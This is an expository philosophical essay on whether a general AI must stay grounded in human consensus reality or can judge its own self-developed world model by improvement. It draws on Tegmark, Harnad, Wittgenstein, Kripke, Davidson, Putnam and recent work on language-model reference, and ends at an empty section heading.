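# Does a general AI need to share our reality? Grounding, self-developed world models and how to judge them

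## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. To act, such a system needs some picture of what things are around it, how they behave, and what its actions will lead to. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what would make that picture good. Some hold that the system must keep checking it against the reality that people share and agree on. Others hold that the system can build its own picture, which should be judged by whether it gets better.

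Suppose a robot with touch sensors in its grippers spends a month handling the things on a kitchen table, without being given any words. By the end it can tell the things apart reliably and has sorted them into groups, but the groups aren't ours. It puts the bread roll with the sponge because both spring back after being squeezed. It puts a full bottle and an empty one in different groups because they swing differently when lifted, though most people would call them the same kind of thing. Is the robot's picture of the table wrong, or only different?

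In 2018, members of a forum run by Numenta debated a similar case in a thread titled *Reality for machine intelligence*. Numenta studies how the neocortex learns and builds software on the same principles. One member complained that the company's system could signal that it had met a pattern before, but not whether the pattern was, say, a lion or a tiger. Another described a system that learns a set of objects by moving its sensors over them. People tell it only that the objects are different. It forms internal representations that no human would recognise, and people can then write a separate classifier that attaches human words to them.

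In the forum's version, people have already done part of the sorting. The kitchen robot does all of it itself, so its groups can differ from ours, and it also lacks our names for them.

### Three realities

The terms in the forum discussion come from *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), a book by the physicist Max Tegmark that distinguishes external, internal and consensus reality.

External reality is the world as it is, whatever anyone believes about it. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) treats the existence of "an external physical reality completely independent of us humans" as a hypothesis and acknowledges that some people, including solipsists, reject it.

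Internal reality is the world as one system represents it to itself. A passage that the quotation site Quotewise attributes to Tegmark compares it to a car's dashboard, which shows the driver speed, fuel and engine temperature but leaves out nearly everything else about the car. The robot's dashboard would show different things from ours. Contributors to the forum thread *Reality for machine intelligence* disagreed about whether anyone could read another system's internal reality directly. One thought that you could in principle give a machine the same sensors and much the same wiring as a human brain, plot both systems' patterns for "red" on paper and compare them. Others answered that internal reality always stays private, and that people and machines can only agree on which symbol goes with which perception.

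Consensus reality is harder to define, because Tegmark and the forum mean different things by it. The forum uses it to mean how intelligent beings communicate, for example by agreeing on how long a foot is and what to call a pigeon. According to one post, a consensus reality therefore needs more than one intelligent system. The idea Tegmark (2008) describes in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* doesn't require communication. He separates the "bird's eye view" of a mathematician studying the equations of physics from the "frog's eye view" of a creature living inside the world they describe, and puts a "consensus view" between the two. When you stand on your head, the world seems to turn upside down, and you correct for that without thinking. Other observers make their own corrections. A colour-blind cat, a bat using sonar and a robotic vacuum cleaner have very different inner views,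 but they "all agree on whether the door is open". According to Wolf (2016), a review of *Our Mathematical Universe*, the book kept this idea but renamed it consensus reality.

So a robot that has never met a person could fully share Tegmark's consensus view and have no part in the forum's consensus reality. The forum's sense is more useful for the dispute about AGI because it refers specifically to what people contribute. From here on, "consensus reality" means the descriptions, categories, units and names that a community agrees on. The open door belongs to external reality, or at least to the part of it that any competent observer can detect.

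Tegmark's earlier paper also helps explain the difference between lacking our names and lacking our groups. Tegmark argues that a complete description of external reality would have to make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that share none of our concepts. He calls the human wording in our theories "baggage" and shows how to remove it with a small example. It has two elements, 0 and 1, and the rules 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. If we write "even" for 0, "odd" for 1, "and" for the plus sign and "make" for the equals sign, the last rule becomes "odd and odd make even", and the other three convert the same way. Both versions describe exactly the same structure.

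The robot groups the things on the table by whether they are springy or hard, while we group them by whether they are food. It therefore puts the roll and the sponge in the same group, and we separate them. A translation list of this kind would work only if the robot had grouped the things as we do and just given the groups different names, such as 17 and 42.

That doesn't yet make the robot wrong. Tegmark says that people introduced concepts such as cells, organisms and cultures because they are convenient, and that in principle one could derive everything without them. "Food" looks like such a concept. It refers to something real, what a human gut can digest, but the robot has no gut.

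### Grounding

The robot has plenty of contact with things but no words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad worried about the reverse, a machine with words but no contact with things. He called this the symbol grounding problem: how can the symbols inside a machine mean anything to the machine itself, and not just to the people who read its output?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his argument, which imagines a system that knows no language and has only a comprehensive Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The system can look up any string of characters and find the string that defines it, then look up the characters in that definition and find more strings. No lookup ever connects a string to a thing, such as a horse or a cup of tea, so learning Chinese this way seems hopeless.

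Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, the older style of programming in which a computer manipulates discrete symbols by explicit rules. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, could follow an instruction such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, but only because its code already fixed which virtual objects "red" and "block" stood for. In Harnad's view, the meaning in such a system is extrinsic because it depends entirely on human interpreters. Grounding is the general term for whatever would solve this problem by connecting a system's internal states or words to the things they are about.

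Unfortunately people use the word for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

- Referential grounding makes a word or an internal state stand for a particular thing in the world. "Paris" refers to the city, and so does a map of Paris.
- Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to perception and movement, as when "football" calls up the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch.
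- Relational grounding links words to other words. You learn part of what "bachelor" means by learning that bachelors are unmarried men.
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for example by asking "which dog?"
- Epistemic grounding links words to a store of information. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, searched a base of medical facts and rules when a user gave it symptoms.

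Harnad's dictionary has relational grounding in abundance, and it doesn't help. His own remedy was sensorimotor: connect the symbols to representations that come from the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this ties one kind of representation to another kind inside the same system, and leaves open how the sensory kind hooks onto the world. They conclude that referential grounding is the one the problem is really about. (Whether language models, neural networks trained to predict text, have it is a dispute of its own.)

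The robot clearly has sensorimotor grounding. It has no communicative grounding, because it has never had to agree with anyone on what counts as what. It also has no epistemic grounding in the sense of a reference work to consult. It may have referential grounding, because its state for the bread roll arose from handling that roll and guides what it does with it, though a theory of reference might require more.

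A representation can refer to something and still be wrong about it. A map of Paris with a bridge in the wrong place is still a map of Paris. Even if the robot's states refer to the things on the table, it could be mistaken about every one of them. Reference also doesn't guarantee agreement with anyone else. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the same expression may relate to the world differently for different speakers, because they perceive and conceptualise things differently, so they have to negotiate a common way of connecting words to things.

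### World models and calibration

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries in its head a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions. The model lets it try out alternatives and react to a danger before meeting it. Craik didn't require the model to look like what it represents. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea but predicts the height of the tide.

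Engineers now use the term "world model" more narrowly, to mean a learned estimate of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of each possible next situation *s′* given the present situation *s* and an action *a*. A system with such an estimate can predict where different actions lead, compare the results and choose between the actions. A contributor to another Numenta forum thread, *Intelligence*, made this process part of a definition of intelligence, in which an intelligent thing makes a statistical model from its inputs, has states it wants that model to be in, simulates ways of getting there, and learns from the outcome of each attempt.

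The robot's world model is whatever lets it predict how the roll will respond to a squeeze. Its worldview is that model plus the concepts it uses to divide up the world, such as its springy group. Two systems could predict the same squeezes equally well and still have different worldviews.

In statistics, a forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. In symbols, P(event | forecast = *p*) = *p*. A calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell a wet day from a dry one. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated in the long run.

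The dispute over AGI mostly uses the word in a broader sense, closer to what a technician does to an instrument: you compare its readings with a standard and correct it. The standard can be of two kinds. You can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, or by holding it next to your neighbour's thermometer. If the neighbour's reads two degrees high, the second procedure gives you agreement and a wrong temperature. (Whether to mark the melting point as 0 or as 32 is another matter again. The ice has no bearing on that, and you have to go along with whoever will read the scale.)

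Calibrating a system means correcting it by comparing either its predictions with what happens (calibration against the world) or its judgements with human judgements (calibration against people). The statistical test works for both. We can check whether the robot's 70% forecasts that a thing will spring back come true 70% of the time, or whether people call 70% of the things it gives a 70% chance of being "food" by that name.

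Calibrating a learning system against people is also never finished. *Reality for machine intelligence* notes that a hard-coded link between a system's internal states and its signals to people breaks when the system's world model shifts. For example, a robot that learned last month to flash a green light for its group of springy things may since have split that group in two.

### Three positions

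The term "shared reality" covers both the world and what people agree to say about it. Distinguishing the two gives three positions on whether an AGI needs to share our reality. People usually present only two, that an AGI must stay in touch with shared reality or that it can develop a reality of its own.

On the first view, the system must keep agreeing with people. The forum member who didn't mind whether red looks the same to everyone, but did care "that we agree that it is red", was close to this view. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is a check of the same general kind. The robot fails if it keeps grouping the roll with the sponge after people have shown it that they don't. When someone asks it to put the food away, it will put the sponge in the bread bin too.

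On the second view, the system must keep being corrected by the world, with or without people. Another post in *Reality for machine intelligence* gives the example of an animal, which must somehow code and evaluate places, objects and mates, or it won't live to reproduce. The robot may group things as it likes, but it fails if the roll goes stale and crumbles in its gripper, and it still expects the next stale roll to spring back.

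The third position is that a system's worldview may be judged by whether it improves on the system's earlier one. The robot fails if another month of handling leaves its picture of the world no better than before. The closest idea on the forum is a definition in *Intelligence*, "the ability to change your mind to improve your circumstances". The same discussion considered a self-driving car that had learned to drive in Los Angeles, stopped learning, and then coped perfectly well in New York. The definition's proponent refused to call the car intelligent, describing it as a brain-dead copy of the mind that had done the learning.

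The three positions give different verdicts on the same robot:

| What the robot does | It must agree with people | It must be corrected by the world | Its own improvement may be the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the roll with the sponge; predicts squeezes better each week | Failure | No failure | No failure |
| Fetches "food" correctly on request; never learns that stale rolls crumble | No failure | Failure | Failure, at least about rolls |
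| Predicts well, then stops learning | Failure if people's categories change | Failure once the things on the table change | Failure, unless it had nothing left to improve |
| With its grippers switched off, reworks its groups into fewer and tidier ones | Failure, unless the new groups happen to be ours | Failure if it never tests the new groups | No failure, if tidier counts as better |

The bottom row is the difficult case. While the robot is squeezing things, the second and third positions are hard to tell apart, because getting better mostly means getting more squeezes right. With the grippers off, the robot needs another way to judge whether the new groups are an improvement, and all it has left is a standard it already holds, such as a preference for fewer groups. The forum's definition doesn't settle whether that is enough, since "circumstances" could mean the state of the kitchen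 or only the state of the robot's picture of it.

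## Arguments that meaning depends on other people

A robot that reworks its groups with its grippers switched off has only its own standard to judge them by. Some philosophers think that such a standard doesn't count as one. On their view, the robot's groups aren't about anything until someone else is involved, so the robot can't get them right or wrong. The main arguments come from Ludwig Wittgenstein and his interpreter Saul Kripke, Donald Davidson, and Hilary Putnam. These arguments give other people quite different roles, and the differences matter for an AGI.

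### A diary that nobody else can read

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary each time she has a certain sensation. She can't define "S" in words, and she can't point to the sensation as she could point to a chair. So she concentrates on the sensation while she writes "S", and hopes to remember the connection.

A week later she has a feeling and writes "S" again. To check whether it is the same sensation, she can only consult her memory of what "S" stood for, and that memory is what she wanted to check. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the story in it is true. He concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so the word "right" has no use here. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* explains that he is relying on the premise that "table", for example,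 is a meaningful word and not a squiggle only because some uses of it are correct and others are incorrect.

*five private language arguments* (2007) acknowledges that exactly what Wittgenstein meant to prove is contentious. But he was clearly discussing signs that nobody else could learn, and other people could learn the robot's group of springy things. Anyone with a hand can squeeze the roll and the sponge and find out what they have in common. Wittgenstein also allows that people might talk only to themselves while they work, and that an explorer who watched them might manage to translate what they said.

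He also describes a case in which the diarist's sign gets a use without a second person. She finds that whenever she writes "S", a gauge shows her blood pressure rising. She can then tell from the feeling alone that her blood pressure is up, and it no longer matters whether she has recognised "the same" feeling each time.

While the robot is squeezing things, its grippers provide a check on its groups, as the gauge does in the diarist's case. With the grippers off, the robot is closer to the diarist without a gauge. If it prefers the new groups because there are fewer of them, it could still be wrong because it miscounted, but if it prefers them only because they seem better, nothing could show that it is mistaken.

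### Plus and quus

Kripke thought Wittgenstein had found a problem that goes well beyond sensations. He explained it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an example from arithmetic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Kripke's Wittgenstein* follows closely.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then tells you that the answer is 5, if you want to use "+" as you have always used it. What you have meant by "+" all along, he suggests, is a different function called quus:

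*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and they agree on every other sum you have ever done. They differ on 68 and 57, where quus gives 5 because 68 isn't less than 57.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that you remember your past perfectly. He asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus and not quus. If there is no such fact, nothing you meant makes 125 the answer you ought to give.

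Your past answers don't show which function you meant, since they fit both. The instructions you learned, such as "count the two heaps together", don't show it either, because the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning as well, and then do the same to whatever words you use to explain it.

A more promising answer is that you meant plus because you are disposed to give sums. You would have said 125 if anyone had asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out what Kripke's sceptic says against this:

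- Your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before taking them in, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only there.
- You might be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call that an error. But if she means whatever function her answers fit, then 28 is the correct answer for the function she means.
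- A disposition is a fact about what you will answer, and the sceptic asked about what you should answer.

Kripke also considers a machine that embodies the rule. He objects that a machine is finite too and can break down. Whether an odd result counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine's designer wanted it to do.

This applies quite directly to trained networks. Suppose an engineer trains a network on sums below 57 and it then returns 5 for 68 + 57. She calls that a failure because she wanted an adder, but the network's weights equally well describe a device that computes quus. Nobody wanted the kitchen robot to have a springy group. If it starts putting frozen rolls in with the sponges, we can't appeal to a designer's wish to decide whether it has misapplied its old group or the group was always "springy things and frozen rolls".

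There might even have been no rule at all. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who runs one leg of a pair of dividers along a line while the other leg traces a second path. He concentrates hard and keeps changing the distance between the legs, but in no apparent pattern. He may feel that he is following a rule, but that feeling doesn't guarantee that there is one.

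### What a community adds

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to accept that no fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, and to ask instead when people are entitled to say that you did. In his example, a shopper hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts to five, handing over an apple at each number. If two people's uses of "five" keep agreeing like this, each is entitled to say that the other means five by it. If one of them started giving bizarre answers, the other would no longer be entitled to say so.

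Imagine a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since birth and uses the word "green". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "green" then applies to a thing if and only if Crusoe feels confident that it does, so he cannot be confident and wrong. Once he has neighbours, "green" applies if and only if they are inclined to apply it, so he can confidently call a blue leaf "green" and be mistaken.

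Blackburn argued that the sceptic's questions also apply to a community. Its members together have a finite set of dispositions, which fits addition but also fits some function that differs from addition for sums too large for any of them to manage. They have no further community to consult, so whatever seems right to all of them is right. And if Crusoe lacked others to check himself against, he could instead compare what he does today with the signs he left last year. He need not rely on his own word alone, because if he painted a mark on every pot that leaked, he can pour in some water and find out whether he marked the right pots.

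Blackburn also thought that the point about finite dispositions was weaker than it looks. A glass is disposed to break if you strike it on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps you are disposed to add enormous numbers in the same sense. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without first being altered, whereas you would need a brain the size of the universe to do the sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Boghossian. If he is right, the same problem applies to a community, because a billion brains are also finite.

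Other critics went back to what Wittgenstein says about practice. Colin McGinn, and Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, argued that following a rule requires many occasions but not other people, so Crusoe can do it alone. Christopher Peacocke and John McDowell defended a communal reading. Peacocke held that we need public criteria to separate what is right from what merely seems right to one person. The dispute is still open, and anyone who bases an argument about AI on the communal reading should acknowledge this.

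A whole community can also be wrong by its own standards. Suppose a household keeps a realistic wax apple in the fruit bowl, and everyone who sees it calls it food. Then a guest bites it and discovers the wax. By "food" the household meant things you can eat, so it had been wrong about the apple all along, and taking a vote could never have revealed the mistake.

Kripke replies that he is describing when people may say that someone follows a rule. He doesn't define the right answer as the one the community gives, and he explicitly warns against that reading. He also says that his argument concerns an individual "considered in isolation", which is different from one who is physically alone. If we look at Crusoe from our ship and judge that he is adding, we have applied our own standards to him and in that sense taken him into our community, even if he never meets us.

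That reply defends Kripke against the wax apple example, but it makes his position much less useful to someone who thinks an AGI has to stay in touch with people. Like Crusoe, a robot that has never met anyone could count as following a rule, provided we would accept it as doing so if we watched it work.

### Triangulation

Davidson's argument starts from the causes of a response. When a dog salivates when a bell rings, we naturally say it is responding to the bell. It is also responding to the vibrations in the air beside its ears and to the firing of nerves inside them. These are all links in one causal chain, and they normally occur together, so nothing in the dog's behaviour shows that it is responding to the bell in particular.

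A second creature that hears the same bell has its own ears and nerves, but if we trace the causes of each creature's response back, the two lines meet at the bell. If each creature also notices how the other responds, it can connect that response with the bell. Davidson called this triangulation, and he thought that without it there would be no answer to the question of what a creature's thoughts are about.

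Davidson also used the triangle to explain how creatures could grasp the difference between believing something and its being so. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he argued that they can't have beliefs without some grasp of this difference, and he thought they could get it only by communicating with one another. When two people who normally react alike to a thing react differently, at least one of them may be wrong. Davidson therefore tied thought closely to language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "Davidsonian" the view that thoughts and words depend on each other for their content, with neither coming first.

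The obvious objection is that solitary creatures seem to manage without other people, and Davidson's own comparison invites it. He wrote that someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction a thing lay but not how far away it was. Someone who can move about can work out the distance by taking a second bearing herself. The kitchen robot can likewise squeeze the roll from the left, then from the right, then knock it against the table. Each time the signal reaches it through different sensors, and the roll is what the causal chains have in common.

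Animals do something similar. A desert ant that has wandered far from its nest while foraging can turn round and walk almost straight home. If an experimenter moves it elsewhere before it heads back, it walks the same distance in the same direction, then searches where the nest would have been. It's hard to describe this without saying that the ant keeps track of where its nest is. Tyler Burge makes a general argument of this sort from perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). An animal's visual system can register an object as staying the same size while its image on the retina shrinks, so the system already distinguishes the object from the stimulation.

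A defender of Davidson can grant all of this and rely on his second point. The ant starts searching when it finds no nest, but it surely doesn't think "I was wrong". Davidson accepted the consequence, and denied that a dog barking up an oak believes anything about the cat it was chasing, which has slipped up a nearby maple. Most people will find that hard to accept. If a state can be about a nest, and mistaken about it, in an animal that has no concept of a mistake, then the case for needing a second creature is much weaker. It may still hold for the richer kind of thought that includes wondering whether one is wrong. An AGI would presumably need that kind, but Davidson gives little reason to think that a system that records its own failed predictions couldn't develop it alone.

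Even if Davidson is right, the second creature needn't be human. Two robots at one table, each watching what the other does with the roll, have the arrangement his argument requires. Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) consider this possibility in *The Post-Turing Condition*, though they take the idea of triangulation from the philosopher Markus Gabriel, not Davidson. In their "synthetic triangulation", two machine agents sense the same object from different positions and with different goals. They compare their representations, detect where these differ, and either negotiate an agreement or carry on with the difference. Jelinek and colleagues say that the agents would then coordinate in a "meaning-like" way but wouldn't produce meaning proper, because meaning arises only between subjects.

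Jelinek and colleagues propose adding the human being as a fourth corner, which they call quadrangulation. A system would fail the requirement if its agents settled on an interpretation among themselves that people could no longer dispute or revise. They offer this as a design principle, with no technical implementation, and worry that without it people might lose their part in deciding what things mean. That's a serious concern, but it doesn't show that the two robots' states aren't about the roll. The paper assumes, without arguing for it, that only subjects can mean things.

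### Elms and beeches

Putnam's argument requires much less of other people than Kripke's or Davidson's does. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) he admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. He knows much the same about both, that they are fairly large deciduous trees. Yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms, and if he points at a beech and calls it an elm, he has said something false. So the difference in meaning between his two words can't come from any difference he can see between the trees.

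He explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Some people can tell elms from beeches, and everyone else relies on them. Similarly, a jeweller may need to test whether a ring is gold, but the person who wears it can use the word "gold" without knowing the test.

A word's reference can also depend on facts that even experts don't know. Putnam argues that people in 1750 were already referring to H₂O when they said "water", although no chemist of the time knew this. They used the word for whatever has the same nature as the stuff in their rivers, and that nature didn't depend on anyone knowing it. So although Putnam relies on other people to refer to elms, what those trees are depends on external reality.

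John Searle replied in *Intentionality* (1983) that Putnam's concepts of elm and beech aren't the same. Putnam knows that elms aren't beeches, and he can think of an elm as the kind of tree that experts call "elm". If so, his reliance on experts is part of what is in his head. On this view the meaning is in his head too, but he would still need the experts to know which tree he was looking at.

For an AGI, the more important limit is that Putnam shows only that a speaker can refer to something through other people, not that every speaker must. The deferring has to stop with someone who has learned to recognize elms by dealing with them. A robot that has learned to tell rolls from bottles is in the same position with the things on its table. Putnam's account seems better suited to a system that has everyone's words but has never encountered a tree.

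### The octopus and the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described language models this way in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), and they thought that such a system couldn't learn meaning at all. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises their definition of form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and of meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. In their notation, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) of an expression and an intent, and understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. A system trained on form alone receives only the *e* in each pair, so Bender and Koller argue that it has nothing from which to learn the relation.

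They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

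For a while A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can pass as B by replying with a compliment, since B used to respond to inventions that way. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't give useful help.

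The story combines a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction is that a system trained on form will show its lack of understanding as soon as it has to deal with something new. This prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière reported in 2023 that language models answered commonsense questions and explained jokes they hadn't encountered before. One reason may be that the octopus learned from only two people's messages, while a language model trains on a large share of everything people have written.

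The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, because whether a system's words refer is a separate question from whether its answers help. The bear example tests only whether the answers help. An octopus that gave A excellent advice might still not be talking about bears, and Putnam can talk about elms even though his botanical advice is useless.

### Reference by inheritance

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) reply to the sceptics with an argument like Putnam's. As Rhee reports, they hold that a language model's inputs are more than bare form, because people had been using those words to refer to things long before the model processed them. The word "Paris" refers to Paris because of the history of its use in a linguistic community, so a speaker can refer to the city without ever having been there.

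A speaker can refer to something without having true beliefs about it. Kripke pointed out in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms for arithmetic, when Richard Dedekind had discovered them first. These people are wrong about Peano but are still talking about him, because they got his name from someone who got it from someone else, in a chain that goes back to him. Steffen Koch (2025) argues that a model's output can belong to such a chain, at least for proper names and some similar terms.

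In Kripke's account, however, someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you break the chain. It is unclear whether a language model has any such intention. If it doesn't, someone who holds that its words inherit their reference must show that something less is enough, such as training that makes the model use the name as people use it.

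Coelho Mollo and Millière fill the gap in a different way. They ask what makes a system's internal states refer, and by their account two conditions have to hold. Rhee summarises them as follows:

- The state must carry information about the thing, through some causal connection with it.
- The state must have a history of selection that gave it the job of carrying that information.

The causal condition isn't enough by itself, because smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. The selection condition allows for mistakes. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it. If the state that triggers the snap exists because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, then it is mistaken when a pellet sets it off. This difference between seeming right and being right doesn't depend on other frogs.

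Selection history doesn't fully defeat Kripke's sceptic. The frog's history fits the claim that the state was selected for detecting flies, but it also fits the claim that the state was selected for detecting small dark moving things, most of which happened to be flies, much as plus and quus both fit your past sums. But as Blackburn showed, communities face the same difficulty, so it gives no special reason to think meaning depends on other people.

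Neither condition requires a body or a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system trained only on text may achieve referential grounding, while one trained on images as well might not. Text can connect a system causally to a thing through the people who saw it and wrote about it. Training on images as well can select a model for its ability to judge whether a picture and a caption came from the same pair in its training data, which may not be the same as keeping track of the things in the picture.

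Their best candidates are language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If raters reward answers for being true, training favours internal states that track how things are, and not just which word usually comes next. But people do the selecting, so the states are calibrated against people's judgments and are only as good a guide to the world as the raters are. A rater who wrongly believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will select for the wrong state.

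The conditions themselves don't require people, though. The robot's state for the roll is causally connected to the roll, and it survived a month of training because it predicted how the roll would respond to a squeeze. If such learning counts as selection, as it must for language models, the robot has referential grounding without a community.

Rhee accepts much of this but thinks that philosophers have treated reference too simply, as a link between a word and one thing. We judge that someone is referring to Paris by noticing that she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the subject later. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities, memories and associations a referential profile. A language model lacks the parts that come from perception, personal memory and social responsibility. It can still have a derivative profile,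 because people's dealings with the world shaped their language, the language shaped the training data, and the data shaped the numbers inside the model.

Rhee cites studies that found activity patterns inside trained models corresponding to particular entities or facts, though he describes this evidence as indirect. It does suggest that a model can hold a stable representation connected with, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge, which a chain of past uses alone wouldn't explain. His case for profiles is weaker. He starts from how we find out what other people are referring to and ends with a view of what reference is. These could be different things, just as a fever is different from the thermometer reading we use to detect it.

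### Answering for what one says

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that much of this debate focuses on the wrong thing. He draws on Wittgenstein and on Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. When you assert something, you take on a commitment. Others can ask for your reasons, and if you have none, they stop treating you as entitled to the claim. For Brandom, to mean something is to take part in this practice.

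Suppose a language model writes that the last train leaves at 11.40, when it actually leaves at 11.10. A station clerk who said this would owe the stranded passenger an explanation, and people might stop trusting her. The model may produce an apology, but according to Fenoglio it has no standing to lose. He gives three conditions that make the exchange one-sided: only the receiver enforces correctness, only human beings are accountable, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. He therefore sees a model's "hallucinations" as fluent text produced without entitlement, and rejects the usual description of them as failures of reasoning.

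Fenoglio thinks a more capable model wouldn't change this. He considers an experiment in which Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own states. Lindsey found that the model's ability to report these states was limited and very unreliable. Fenoglio argues that even perfect reports wouldn't show that a model is answerable, because being answerable is a position someone holds among others who can challenge and sanction them, and no test of behaviour can show that a system holds it.

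Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, agrees that models don't bear responsibility for what they say as people do, but argues that conversation with them is still real. He compares it to multiplication, which a computer really does, rather than to a storm, which a computer can only simulate. A researcher can put a hypothesis to a model, get an objection, answer it and get a revised objection, with each contribution changing the next. Denis thinks models take part in this give and take, but doesn't think we can credit them with mutual responsibility.

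Fenoglio's description of present systems seems broadly right. He is less convincing when he says that it follows from the nature of rule-following. He argues that Wittgenstein's remarks establish that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. This is close to Kripke's conclusion, which Blackburn, McGinn, and Baker and Hacker all dispute. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position it now lacks. If they could, the obstacle is our current social arrangements.

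His argument also concerns assertion more than reference. A map of Paris represents Paris even though nobody can hold the map to account. People can hold the mapmaker to account, and a model has makers too. The kitchen robot's map of its table has no such author, but it could still be a map of the table.

### One connection or continual contact?

Even if meaning does need a community, it doesn't follow that an AGI must keep checking in with people, because it may need the community only at the start. The word "planet" is a good test case because its agreed meaning changed on a known date.

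An AGI might learn astronomy from texts written before 2005 and then be sealed off from people with a good telescope. According to its texts, the solar system has nine planets, including Pluto. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union, the body that names things in the sky, voted to define a planet in our solar system as an object that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because it shares its part of the solar system with many other icy bodies. Officially there have been eight planets since then.

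The sealed system still classifies Pluto as a planet, and it predicts Pluto's position as well as it ever did. It could even use its telescope to find Eris, the body of about Pluto's size whose discovery, announced in 2005, prompted astronomers to choose a definition of "planet". So it could learn the relevant facts about the solar system for itself, but it could not learn about the astronomers' vote through a telescope.

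Whether the system's statement about Pluto is false depends on what fixes the meaning of its words. If a word gets its reference from a chain of past uses, the chain runs back through the astronomers of 2004, and by their usage the statement is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions also suggest that it is true, because the selection that gave the system's states their function has already happened, and sealing the system doesn't undo it. Putnam's view could support either answer. If the system defers to the experts who taught it, the statement is still true. If it defers to whoever the experts are now, the statement became false in 2006, even though neither the system nor Pluto changed.

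It seems doubtful that astronomers discovered in 2006 that Pluto had never been a planet, the way chemists discovered what water is. Astronomers did learn that Pluto is one of many similar bodies, but they could have defined "planet" differently, and some planetary scientists still think they should have.

Davidson's triangle doesn't require continual contact either, only a second creature for thought to get started. Someone who grows up among people and then spends twenty years alone on an island doesn't stop having thoughts, and nothing in his argument implies that she would. Kripke asks only whether people would accept the system as one of them if they heard it talk. It would agree with them about Mars, Venus and nearly everything else in the sky. They would probably say that it means what they mean by "planet", or what they used to mean, and that the system is out of date.

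Being out of date can still cause mistakes. A pupil who asks the sealed system how many planets there are, and writes "nine" in a test, will lose a mark. Continual contact with people would prevent that, because the system would know what its words now convey to them. To correct it, someone would only have to tell it about the vote, and it would have to adopt the new usage. It wouldn't have to revise anything it believes about Pluto's size or orbit. How often it would need such corrections depends on the word. The meaning of "seven" has been stable for centuries, but "planet" stopped including Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet, in the nineteenth century and Pluto in 2006, and much slang would be out of date within a year.

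## Arguments that a worldview can be judged by its own improvement

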